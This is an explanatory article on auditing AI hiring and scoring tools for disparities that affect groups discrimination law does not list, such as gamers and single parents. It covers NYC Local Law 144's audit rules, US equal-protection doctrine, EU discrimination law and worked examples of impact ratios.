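# Auditing AI systems for unequal outcomes in groups that discrimination law does not list

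## Which groups fairness audits check and which they leave out

A fairness audit of an AI system checks whether the system's decisions turn out worse for some groups than for others. For example, to audit a model that an employer uses to screen job applications, the auditor collects a record of the model's past decisions, sorts the applicants into groups, and compares the share of each group that got through. The findings depend heavily on which groups the auditor chooses. These are typically groups defined by sex and race, because discrimination law names those characteristics.

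A model that predicts who will repay a loan or do well in a job groups people by whatever similarities in the data help the prediction. These groups, called clusters, need not have names or appear in discrimination law. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter (2022) gives dog owners, sad teenagers, video gamers, single parents, gamblers and poor people as examples of groups that companies already use to choose advertisements or set prices. An audit by sex and race can find no disparity even when one of these groups gets very bad outcomes.

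A protected ground is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which a law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. An unlisted group is one defined by a characteristic that the applicable law does not name, so the same group can be unlisted in one place and protected in another. Direct discrimination (in the US, disparate treatment) means treating someone worse because of a protected ground, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Indirect discrimination (in the US, disparate impact) means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Wachter's example is poor working conditions for part-time staff, which usually hurt women more than men even though the rule does not mention sex. Part-time work is then a proxy for sex, meaning a neutral feature that correlates with a protected ground and can stand in for it.

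Comparing outcomes bears mostly on indirect discrimination. The shares show that women do worse, but not whether anyone meant it, which feature caused it, or whether the employer has a good justification. The usual yardstick is the impact ratio:

impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Under the four-fifths rule in US federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, quote the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, as calling it "merely a rule of thumb".

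### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for fairness within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers software whose score, label or ranking is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides a human conclusion. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

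The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to compute a selection rate and an impact ratio for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the fourteen combinations of the two. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race the employer does not know.

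Even in these audits, small groups are a problem because a single selection can change the ratio substantially. In a sample table in the rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up less than 1%. The summary must still report their number and selection rate.

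The rule also covers tools that sort applicants into categories the tool creates, and gives "leadership styles" as an example. The auditor must compute how often each sex and each race receives each label, but not how the people with a given label fare afterwards. People who share a label are therefore not among the groups whose outcomes the audit has to check.

The required audit also leaves out some protected grounds. Gerchick and colleagues point to disability, pregnancy and age, where hiring discrimination has long been a concern, and cite research that attributes the narrow list partly to industry lobbying. Employers could have voluntarily included more groups. The team spent hundreds of hours searching for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 116, nearly all of which reported only the required categories.

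Those audits are shaky on their own terms. In 53% of them at least one impact ratio fell below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together, never by sex alone. And 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues let all the unidentified applicants, *x* in number, belong to one group, and asked how low and how high that group's selection rate could then be:

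selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

Suppose a group has 100 known applicants, 40 of them selected, and there are 20 more applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%. If the most selected group has a rate of 45%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.74, although the published figure would be 0.89. Under this assumption, which the team acknowledges is a worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% if the unidentified applicants resemble the identified ones. For a group that no employer records, such as gamers, the calculated selection rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

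Local Law 144 does not require any particular action on the results of an audit, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers. Other laws determine what follows from a bad ratio. The guide also forbids auditors to infer missing data, for example by guessing an applicant's race from a surname.

The law was still in force in August 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026), but the city had done little to enforce it. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged enforcement over the first two years "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached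 the right department. City staff had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones.

This may be changing. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports more money and staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner with an early focus on algorithmic decisions. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. But the commitments DLA Piper lists cover complaint handling, staff training, written procedures and demonstrations of the tools. Improving enforcement in these ways would produce more reliable figures for the groups already audited.

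### A disparity that nobody computed

In an invented example of this gap, a thousand people apply for a job, half of them men and half women. A screening tool selects 40% of the men and 38% of the women. The applicants include 200 gamers, 100 of each sex, and the tool selects 22% of them.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
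| Women | 500 | 190 | 38% | 0.95 |
| Gamers | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.51 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 346 | 43.25% | 1.00 |

The employer would publish the top two rows. Their ratio of 0.95 is well above four fifths, so the tool passes. No one would have a reason to calculate the ratio of 0.51 for gamers. Because the gamers are evenly split between the sexes, the penalty lowers the rates for men and women alike and doesn't show up in the comparison between them.

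A tool can pass an audit for sex even if it halves the chances of a group made up entirely of men. If all 200 gamers were men and the selection rates stayed at 22% for gamers and 43.25% for everyone else, the tool would select 34.75% of men and 43.25% of women. The ratio would be 0.80, which just clears the threshold, because the 300 men who do not play games raise the overall rate for men.

None of this proves that the tool treats gamers unfairly. With 200 of them, the gap is far too large to be chance, but they might have been less qualified for the job. Some group will always do badly, because the rejected applicants are themselves a group. In the interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?* (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022), Wachter says that anything could be a group, even Labrador owners who speak Spanish, and that protecting every conceivable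 group would be absurd. Passing an audit also doesn't prove that a tool is fair on the grounds the audit covers. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study of hiring tools that can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race.

### Unlisted and incomprehensible groups

Wachter divides the groups on which a model can base decisions into three types. The first is protected groups and their proxies, which existing law can in principle reach. The second is unlisted groups that people can understand but that have no special importance in law, such as dog owners or gamers. The third is incomprehensible groups, whose defining features or boundaries people cannot understand.

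A group can be incomprehensible because the features that define it mean nothing to a human observer, as with single pixels in a picture or the movements of a mouse across a web page. It can also be incomprehensible because people understand the features but can't explain why the line between groups falls where it does. Wachter's example of this second kind is a program that sorts social media users into clusters by how often they use certain words.

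Wachter's division assumes that unlisted and incomprehensible groups do not correlate with protected ones, because a group that does can count as a proxy. She holds that such correlations are rare in practice, but an auditor cannot assume this about any particular cluster, so someone has to measure the correlation before classifying it.

The classification matters because a claim of indirect discrimination currently requires showing that an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a significant disadvantage. Gamers who can show only that the tool rejects gamers cannot meet this requirement. Members of an incomprehensible group face a further obstacle, since they often will not know that the group exists. New York relied on complaints to enforce its law, but people in this position would not know what to complain about. Wachter wants the law to cover both kinds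 of group, arguing that models turn such memberships into traits people cannot control.

Four clusters will serve to test the legal criteria, chosen because they differ in how easily anyone could recognise them.

- Single parents know that they are single parents, and so do tax offices and schools. Wachter takes the example from guidelines on profiling that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018. It is a doubtful member of her unlisted type, because most single parents are women and the group may prove to be a proxy for sex.
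- Gamers also know who they are, more or less. Whether someone who plays on a phone during the commute belongs is up to whoever builds the model.
- Users of a default web browser are people who kept the browser that came with their device. The definition is perfectly clear, but hardly anyone would think of these people as a group. In the interview Wachter imagines an applicant who misses out on a job because of a browser one day and because of shopping habits the next. She names no employer that has done this.
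- The nameless cluster consists of people whom a model puts together because of some combination of how they scroll and click. Wachter speaks of "people who scroll slowly", which is still a description that one can understand. Here the combination is too intricate for that, and no description exists.

Of the four groups, gamers are the subject of the most specific claim of real harm, but the evidence for it is thin. Wachter states in a footnote that being labelled a video gamer can lower a person's score in China's social credit system, citing a 2019 WIRED UK article by the journalist Nicole Kobie. She does not say there which score she means, how far it falls or what the person loses, and she cites no data from the scoring system itself. This does not establish that any lender has rejected people for playing games. Wachter discusses loans only hypothetically, saying that if someone found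 a link between gaming and earning potential, gamers could lose out on credit, insurance or job advertisements. Her example can still be used to test how the law would treat such a penalty, whether or not anyone has imposed one.

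## How US and EU law choose protected grounds

Gamers have no legal protection as gamers because neither legislatures nor courts have chosen to give them any. Legislatures choose protected grounds by listing them in a statute or treaty, as the US Congress did in 1964 when it barred employers from discriminating by race and sex. Courts decide how strong a reason they will require for treating one group worse than another. They may require a very strong reason for a distinction by race, but only a minimal one for a distinction by type of car.

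Similar considerations guide US and EU law in choosing protected grounds, and Wachter sorts them under four headings. Immutability or choice concerns whether people can help having the characteristic, and relevance concerns whether it has anything to do with the decision. Historical disadvantage covers past oppression and stigma and their lasting harms. Social salience means that perceived membership in a group shapes social interactions across many settings. Wachter assembled the four from North American and European law. No statute lists them as a checklist, and courts have picked among them rather freely.

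### Levels of review in US constitutional law

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts cannot apply this literally, because almost every law treats some people worse than others. For example, states charge their own residents less for university and pay some benefits only to people below a certain income. Courts therefore allow most distinctions and closely review only those based on a few grounds, known as suspect classifications. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the Supreme Court restated the three levels of review.

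- Rational basis review is the default. A distinction survives if it bears a rational relation to some legitimate end, and any plausible reason will do.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to sex. The state must show that the distinction serves an important objective and is substantially related to it.
- Strict scrutiny applies to race, national origin and alienage, which means not being a citizen. The state needs a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

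Suppose a state agency used a model to select benefit claims for fraud checks, and the model selected gamers' claims unusually often. Under rational basis review, the agency would need only a plausible link between gaming and fraud, even if most gamers are honest, because courts applying this standard accept imprecise classifications. If the model used race in the same way, the agency would very probably lose. Much of the argument in these cases is therefore about which level of review applies.

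### From *Carolene Products* to *Cleburne*

The test for a suspect classification goes back to the fourth footnote of *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938). The justices applied little scrutiny in upholding a ban on shipping skimmed milk mixed with vegetable fat, but in the footnote they suggested that "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might call for a more searching inquiry. Judges normally leave it to voters to get bad laws repealed, but a minority that the majority shuts out of politics cannot count on this. The argument applies whether or not members of the minority could leave the group.

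Immutability became prominent in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973). The armed forces gave a serviceman extra benefits for his wife automatically, while a servicewoman had to prove that her husband depended on her for more than half his support. Four justices wanted strict scrutiny for sex, which they called "an immutable characteristic determined solely by the accident of birth". They added that sex, unlike intelligence, often has no bearing on what a person can do. Without this point, their argument would also have covered intelligence, which universities are free to consider. They also relied on a long history of laws built on stereotypes and on the high visibility of sex. They never won a fifth vote for strict scrutiny, and in 1976 the court adopted intermediate scrutiny instead.

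Poverty failed the test in the same year as *Frontiero*. In *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez*, families challenged Texas's school funding system, which left districts with little taxable property short of money. The court found the supposed class "large, diverse, and amorphous", since poor people did not all live in poor districts. It also found no history of deliberate unequal treatment or political exclusion severe enough to justify special protection. Poor people, one of Wachter's examples of an unlisted group, did not qualify even though they have a name and an obvious disadvantage.

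In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities. The US Supreme Court accepted that such a disability is immutable but refused to make it a suspect ground, because it is relevant to many things a state may legitimately do and because legislators had been passing laws to help people who have one. The home still won, because the city did not require this permit for comparable buildings and the court could find no rational basis for the difference.

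Even under the weakest review, a court can strike down a distinction that nobody can justify. An agency whose model penalised an unnamed cluster of people might lose if it could not show that membership in the cluster predicted anything. If the model did predict well, that would probably be enough to justify the distinction.

By 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court had condensed its test for suspect classes into three factors. It asks whether the group has "obvious, immutable, or distinguishing characteristics" that make it discrete, whether it has historically suffered discrimination, and whether it is a minority or politically powerless. Wachter's scheme has no separate heading for political power. Older people have failed the test, and in *Skrmetti* Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that, as far as she could tell, the Court has never accepted a new suspect class under it.

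### Immutability and history in *Skrmetti*

*Skrmetti* concerned a Tennessee law that forbids doctors to give minors puberty blockers or hormones for gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when someone's gender identity and sex do not match. The majority held that the law classifies by age and medical use. Neither calls for close review, so the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without deciding whether transgender people are a suspect class. *Skrmetti Beyond Scrutiny*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the decision gave little guidance.

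Barrett took up the question anyway, in a concurrence that Justice Clarence Thomas joined. A concurrence does not bind other courts, but hers is the fullest recent account of the test by sitting justices. She argued that transgender status is not immutable, because no one can definitively identify it at birth, the plaintiffs had first felt dysphoria at different ages, and some people later detransition. She also thought the group too varied to be discrete, since it is not defined by a fixed, easily identified characteristic that all its members share. Her third objection was that transgender status is relevant to policy on health care, toilets and sports teams, and that strict review would have judges second-guessing policy in all three areas.

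Few clusters would qualify if the law protected only immutable traits. People are not born gamers or single parents. Users of a default browser are easy to identify from their devices, but they can switch browsers in a minute.

Barrett's account of history is narrower still. She would count only discrimination in the law itself, not the discrimination in jobs, housing and education, much of it by private parties, that the plaintiffs had relied on. She reasoned that the Fourteenth Amendment restrains states, so private prejudice is no reason to suspect that a legislature will violate the Constitution. She added that judges can examine old statutes more reliably than they can measure how much private discrimination is enough. She would judge political powerlessness by the same evidence. On this reading, a cluster that a model formed last year has no relevant history, even if many employers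 have since rejected its members. A cluster that nobody can describe can hardly acquire one, because legislators would have to single it out.

*Deconstructing the Immutability and Political Powerlessness Standards*, an article about the concurrence, argues from precedent that Barrett's account of immutability is misguided. Alienage fits that account badly, since many non-citizens can become citizens and strict scrutiny still covers them. Barrett treats alienage as a special case that rests as much on Congress's control of immigration as on equal protection.

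### The 2026 rulings on transgender athletes

The U.S. Supreme Court did not change its test for suspect classes when it decided *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* and *Little v. Hecox* together on 30 June 2026. West Virginia and Idaho limit girls' and women's school teams to people of female biological sex. Six justices treated this as a distinction by sex, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld both laws on grounds of safety and fair competition. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for them that they did not need to decide which level of review applies to transgender status, because the laws would pass either way.

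The justices disagree more than this suggests. Barrett, Thomas and Samuel Alito have written or joined opinions against suspect status. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued for it again in 2026, in a footnote to an opinion that Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. The other three have not committed to either view.

The case made it clearer how closely a rule has to fit the people it covers. B. P. J., a transgender girl, had taken puberty blockers and argued that the states' reasons did not apply to girls like her. Kavanaugh answered that a rule must fit the general problem, and that a state need not make exceptions for particular athletes or small subgroups. An especially large subgroup that did not fit might still show that the rule was too loose. Sotomayor objected that the U.S. Supreme Court had already protected a minority that a rule did not fit when it opened the Virginia Military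 Institute to the women who wanted its harsh training and could cope with it.

Predictive models also generalise from groups to their members. After this ruling, someone about whom a state's model is wrong will probably find it harder to win a challenge by showing that the generalisation is false for them. How much harder is uncertain, because Kavanaugh stressed that sports are unusual, and that in ordinary employment and education the government often has to treat people without regard to sex.

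### Private companies and statutory lists

None of these cases would help a gamer rejected by a private employer, because the Constitution binds government. As Barrett noted in *Skrmetti*, private discrimination is not in itself unconstitutional, "even if morally blameworthy". Companies must obey statutes, but the main federal ones protect only the grounds they list. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin in employment. Later acts added disability and, for workers aged 40 and over, age. The lists vary by activity. Lenders may not discriminate by marital status, and landlords may not discriminate against families with children, but Title VII names neither ground.

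Legislatures can protect a group that does not meet the courts' criteria if enough members vote for it. Courts apply only rational basis review to age and disability under the Constitution, but Congress protected both by statute. New York City added height and weight to its list in 2023, and the city council did not have to prove that weight is immutable or that old laws had singled out heavy people.

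### Closed lists in the European Union

European law uses several kinds of list. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022), in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*, classify them by which grounds a provision covers and which justifications it allows. A fully closed system lists both exhaustively, while a fully open one lists neither, so judges may examine any difference in treatment and accept any good justification. Hybrid systems combine open and closed elements.

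The EU's main discrimination directives protect only the grounds they list, and they apply to companies through national law. One covers racial or ethnic origin in many areas of life. Another covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in employment. Two more cover sex, one at work and one in the supply of goods and services. The treaty article that empowers the EU to legislate against discrimination lists only these same grounds, so the EU could not use it to protect gamers, for example, even if every member state agreed.

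The EU's Court of Justice has refused to add grounds to these lists. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), a Spanish catering company had dismissed a woman after months of sick leave. The court held that sickness is not the same as disability and that judges cannot add it to the grounds in the employment directive. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder said that his local authority had dismissed him for being obese. The court found no general principle of EU law against discrimination for obesity, but said that obesity could count as a disability if it hindered someone's work for a long time.

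In *Parris* (2016), the claimant tried to combine two grounds that the directive does list, sexual orientation and age. David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin, wanted his pension scheme to provide for his male partner after his death. The scheme required members to have married or entered a civil partnership before the age of 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64, so no gay man of his age could have met the condition under Irish law. The court found no unlawful discrimination on either ground, and held that combining the two does not create a new category when neither succeeds alone. A 2023 EU directive on pay transparency recognises combined grounds for equal pay, but only when sex is combined with another listed ground.

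In *Parris*, European judges would not combine two listed grounds, whereas New York's hiring audits compare the fourteen combinations of sex and race. The judges are therefore unlikely to recognise a new ground in a cluster, which typically combines many features, such as scrolling speed, postcode and time of day. Wachter also concludes that the court has long opposed new grounds and that, without reform, it probably won't protect groups of this kind.

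Closed lists of exemptions can also cause problems. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a 1998 Dutch case about blood banks that turned away sexually active gay men because of the risk of HIV. Dutch law had no public health exemption for direct discrimination. The Dutch equal treatment commission decided that the rule was about sexual behaviour and so discriminated only indirectly, which allowed the blood banks to offer a justification. A company can similarly hide a forbidden ground behind a neutral one.

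### Open-ended lists and their limits

Other European provisions appear to cover far more grounds. Article 20 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes everyone equal before the law and names no grounds, so in theory it covers distinctions by type of car as well as by ethnicity. Article 21 forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists, which include sex, race, genetic features, property and age. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU, has a similar list that ends with "other status". Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call such lists semi-closed, because the examples limit what judges may add. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention, does not accept every difference between people as a "status".

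The European Court of Human Rights does not treat all accepted grounds equally. It demands "very weighty" reasons for distinctions by ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, but accepts weaker reasons for others. In *Bah v. United Kingdom* (2011), it applied a less strict test to immigration status than to nationality, reasoning that people usually choose to migrate but cannot easily change their nationality. An open list of grounds therefore lets more people bring claims, but those claims then raise much the same questions as in the United States.

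Many claims never reach that stage. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights applies only where another convention right is at stake, and the convention binds states, which may then have to restrain companies. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights applies only to matters covered by EU law. Karsten Kaltoft could not rely on it because the Court of Justice held that his dismissal for obesity fell outside EU law. Both articles are broad enough to include gaming, but they probably do not apply to the gamer whose job application was rejected, and the provisions that do bind employers do not mention gaming.

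### Why some grounds are suspect

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give four reasons for treating a ground as suspect: people may have no control over whether they have the characteristic; decisions based on it may usually rest on stereotypes and prejudice; the group may be vulnerable, or a discrete and insular minority in the sense used in US law; or a history of exclusion and stigma may still influence decisions. Their list partly overlaps with Wachter's. Prejudice falls under her heading of relevance, and vulnerability and history both fall under disadvantage, but their list has no separate entry for social salience.

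One view is that immutability is a poor guide to which grounds the law should protect. Talent and intelligence are largely beyond anyone's control, yet music schools and universities select for them. Religion is something a person can in principle give up, yet nearly every list of protected grounds includes it. On this view, the law protects some choices because they are so close to a person's conscience or identity that nobody can reasonably demand a different one. Protection is weaker for choices further from conscience or identity, which is why European courts protect holding a belief more strictly than wearing a headscarf at work. Canadian courts reach a similar result by treating a characteristic as immutable if changing it would require too great a personal sacrifice.

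Some writers prefer to ask whether a characteristic is irrelevant to the decision and whether the group needs protection. They admit that this is hard to apply, because people disagree about which groups face unfair stereotypes and recognition comes slowly. Their examples of undecided cases include people with little education, low incomes, unhealthy habits or unfavourable genes. An insurer's or lender's model could plausibly pick up any of these characteristics.

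### A semi-closed list for algorithms

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recommend a semi-closed list of grounds for algorithmic decisions, with an open possibility of justification. A closed list is too easy to evade because a model can use proxies, and the victim has to link them to a listed ground before the company has to explain anything. With a fully open list, companies would not know which distinctions might land them in court and might have to justify every one. The examples in a semi-closed list give companies and judges something to compare a new ground with, and they carry the authority of an elected legislature.

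Some Dutch car insurers charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, as in 4A. An online shop could similarly charge users of a particular browser more after finding that they pay less attention to prices. Under a semi-closed list of protected grounds, those customers could challenge the practice directly, without first proving that it hurts women or an ethnic minority. The company would have to show that the distinction served a legitimate aim, was necessary for it, and did not disadvantage customers disproportionately. The more the ground resembled the listed ones, the stronger the company's reasons would have to be. Over time, courts might come to treat low income as a suspect ground.

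For discrimination law in general, they would also give judges a list of example justifications. They would not do this for algorithms, because the uses, from online pricing to policing to medical diagnosis, are too varied for a legislature to foresee what might justify a distinction. They propose a general clause in each country's constitution or statutes, rather than a special equality law for AI or a few new grounds in the existing directives. People could use the clause against both companies and public bodies when more specific laws do not protect them.

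The proposal would help gamers and probably browser users, who could at least make a company explain itself. But if national judges read the new clause as the Strasbourg court reads "other status", a browser might not count as a status at all. Even if it did, it would resemble none of the clause's examples, so a modest statistical link with the company's costs might be enough to justify treating its users differently. Someone also has to bring the case, and unlike the Dutch driver, who knows there is a letter in the house number, a member of the nameless cluster has no ground to name. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede that their system offers limited legal certainty and that some may find it too flexible.

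The table compares the legal sources by Wachter's four criteria. "Partly" in the last column means that judges considered whether the group is visible or has clear boundaries, which is related to social salience but not identical to it. For example, users of a default browser form a group with clear boundaries but no social salience.

| Legal source | Immutability or choice | Relevance | Historical disadvantage | Social salience |
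|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carolene Products*, footnote 4 (1938) | No | No | Prejudice that distorts politics | Partly |
| *Frontiero*, four justices (1973) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| *Rodriguez* (1973) | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| *Cleburne* (1985) | Accepted, but not enough | Decisive | Political power only | No |
| *Skrmetti*, Barrett's concurrence (2025) | Yes, from birth | Yes | Discrimination in law only | Partly |
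| *B. P. J.* and *Hecox*, on transgender status (2026) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU directives | No, the ground must be on the list | No | No | No |
| EU Charter, Articles 20 and 21 | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not in the text |
| Human rights convention, Article 14, as applied in Strasbourg | Yes | Yes, through stereotypes | Yes, through vulnerability | No separate test |

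## When an unlisted cluster is covered through a protected ground

A group can have legal protection even if no list names it. If most members of a cluster are women, a rule that hurts the cluster may be indirect sex discrimination. Some statutes also list a characteristic that all members of a cluster share, such as being unmarried. Single parents, whom some European welfare agencies have scored as more likely to commit fraud, can try to claim protection on either basis. Gamers can try to claim only indirect discrimination by sex or age, and only if the gamers a model penalises are mostly men or mostly young.

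### Single parents in US statutes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders, for almost any kind of loan, to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because someone's income comes from public assistance. Marital status means being married, unmarried or separated, so the Act covers discrimination against single parents for being single but not for being parents. A lender may ask how many children an applicant supports and what they cost. Regulation B, which implements the Act, forbids the lender to use statistics about how likely some category of people is to have children.

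The Fair Housing Act applies to selling, renting and financing homes. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) lists familial status among the Act's seven protected grounds. Familial status means, roughly, living with a child under 18 as the parent or guardian. The Act does not list marital status.

Suppose a model penalises only the combination of being single and having a child, so that single parents do worse than both married parents and childless single people. A single parent seeking a loan would compare herself with married parents, who differ from her only in being married, while one seeking to rent would compare herself with single people who differ only in having no child. A mortgage applicant could make both comparisons.

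Title VII does not list marital or parental status, so a single mother applying for a job has to argue from sex. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), a company hired fathers of pre-school children but not mothers, and the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for women and another for men. That ruling would not help her against a tool that treats single mothers and single fathers equally badly. She would need to show that the tool has a disparate impact on women, which is surprisingly hard to show statistically.

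### A penalty that barely changes the ratio for women

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a job, and 100 of the women and 25 of the men are single parents. A screening tool selects 20% of the single parents and 40% of everyone else.

women selected = 20 + 360 = 380, or 38%

men selected = 5 + 390 = 395, or 39.5%

impact ratio for women = 38 ÷ 39.5 = 0.96

In the example, single parents are half as likely as other applicants to be selected, and 80% of them are women. An audit by sex still finds almost no difference, because nine in ten female applicants are not single parents and their results largely determine the average for women. Even if the tool rejected all single parents, it would select 36% of women and 39% of men, a ratio of 0.92. If women remained four times as likely as men to be single parents, more than a quarter of female applicants would have to be single mothers before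 rejecting all single parents pushed the ratio below 0.8. If the tool only halved single parents' chances, as in the example, more than half of female applicants would have to be single mothers.

A larger sample would not lower the ratio, though it would make the gap easier to distinguish from chance. With 2,000 applicants, chance could easily produce a gap of 1.5 percentage points between women and men. An auditor would need about 16,000 for a gap of that size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The gap between single parents and everyone else is unmistakable with 2,000, but an auditor will find it only if they think to compare those two groups.

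### Who makes up the disadvantaged group

European judges often start with the people a rule hurts and ask how many of them are women. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach when it introduced the concept of indirect discrimination in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a case about a company that excluded part-time staff from its pension scheme.

A later example is *Isabel Elbal Moreno v Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social (INSS)* (2012). Elbal Moreno had worked four hours a week for 18 years, but Spain's pension formula credited her with less than three years of contributions. Courthouse News reports her calculation that she would have had to work for 100 years to earn a pension of $136 a month. The court held that the formula discriminated indirectly by sex. According to Agence Europe's *Discriminatory Spanish pensions legislation*, the court reasoned that the formula hurt long-term part-time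 workers and that at least 80% of part-time workers in Spain were women. The judges did not ask how much the formula lowered the average pension of all Spanish women.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell turned this kind of comparison into a statistic in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, describe it as a metric that fits the court's "gold standard". It starts from a simple difference:

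demographic disparity = women's share of the rejected − women's share of the selected

A positive figure means that women make up a larger share of rejected applicants than of accepted ones. This can happen for innocent reasons, for example if more women apply for the most competitive jobs. Conditional demographic disparity therefore repeats the subtraction within each set of comparable applicants, such as those applying for the same job, and averages the results, giving larger sets more weight. Its inventors meant it as a starting point for judges and auditors, who would still have to decide whether a disparity is unlawful.

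For single parents, the result depends heavily on what the auditor compares.

| Comparison | Figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates of women and men | 38% and 39.5% | Ratio of 0.96 |
| Women and men who escape the penalty | 90% and 97.5% | Ratio of 0.92 |
| Women and men who suffer the penalty | 10% and 2.5% | Four times as many women |
| Women's share of the rejected and of the selected | 50.6% and 49.0% | 1.6 points |
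| Women's share of the penalised and of everyone else | 80% and 48% | 32 points |

The fourth row shows ordinary demographic disparity, which is barely more sensitive than the impact ratio. The last row applies the same subtraction to the penalty instead of the final decision, which is closer to what the court did in Elbal Moreno.

Conditioning can also hide the disparity. If the auditor compares single parents only with each other, and everyone else only with each other, women make up 80% of both the rejected and the selected single parents, and 48% of both the rejected and the selected applicants in the other group, so the conditional disparity is zero. The auditor has then accepted single parenthood as a legitimate explanation, although the dispute is about whether the employer may count it against applicants. Conditioning on the job they applied for would not have this effect.

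The EU's judges do not always choose the comparison most favourable to the claimant. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), they found that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for protection against unfair dismissal, and doubted that the gap was large enough. They added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for years. The gap in the second row of the table is smaller still, at 7.5 points, so a single mother would do better to rely on *Elbal Moreno*. She may not need statistics, because EU law accepts other evidence that a rule disadvantages a protected group, as Weerts and colleagues note.

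She would have to identify the penalty, however. Spain's pension formula was set out in legislation, but a model's penalty on single parents may be spread over dozens of features. Even if she identified it, the employer could try to justify the rule. Gerards and Xenidis explain in *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* that EU law forbids only racial or ethnic discrimination in education, the media and advertising, so single parents could not rely on its ban on sex discrimination there.

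### How close a proxy must be

Some proxies are so close to a protected ground that using them is direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify. Pregnancy is the standard example, and Weerts and colleagues call such a proxy "inseparably linked" to sex. Single parenthood is not such a proxy for sex, because some single parents are men.

For looser proxies, the main obstacle is *Jyske Finans*, decided by the Court of Justice of the EU (2017). A Danish lender asked for extra identification from people seeking a car loan if their driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. According to Farkas's lecture slides, which criticise the ruling, the applicant in the case was born in what is now Bosnia and Herzegovina and had moved to Denmark in 1993. The court held that birthplace is only one of several factors that make up a person's ethnic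 origin, and it found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It required a disadvantage to a particular ethnic group, and people born outside Europe belong to many different ethnic groups.

A cluster built from postcodes, surnames and birthplaces can be hard to audit because it might contain people from twenty minorities and hardly anyone from the majority, without any one minority standing out. Auditors who examined checks on Dutch student grants used a mixed category like this when they compared students with a non-European migration background with other students. Gerards and Xenidis conclude that nobody knows how closely a proxy has to track a ground before EU law applies. A cluster of single parents avoids the problem of mixed minorities because auditors have only two sexes to compare.

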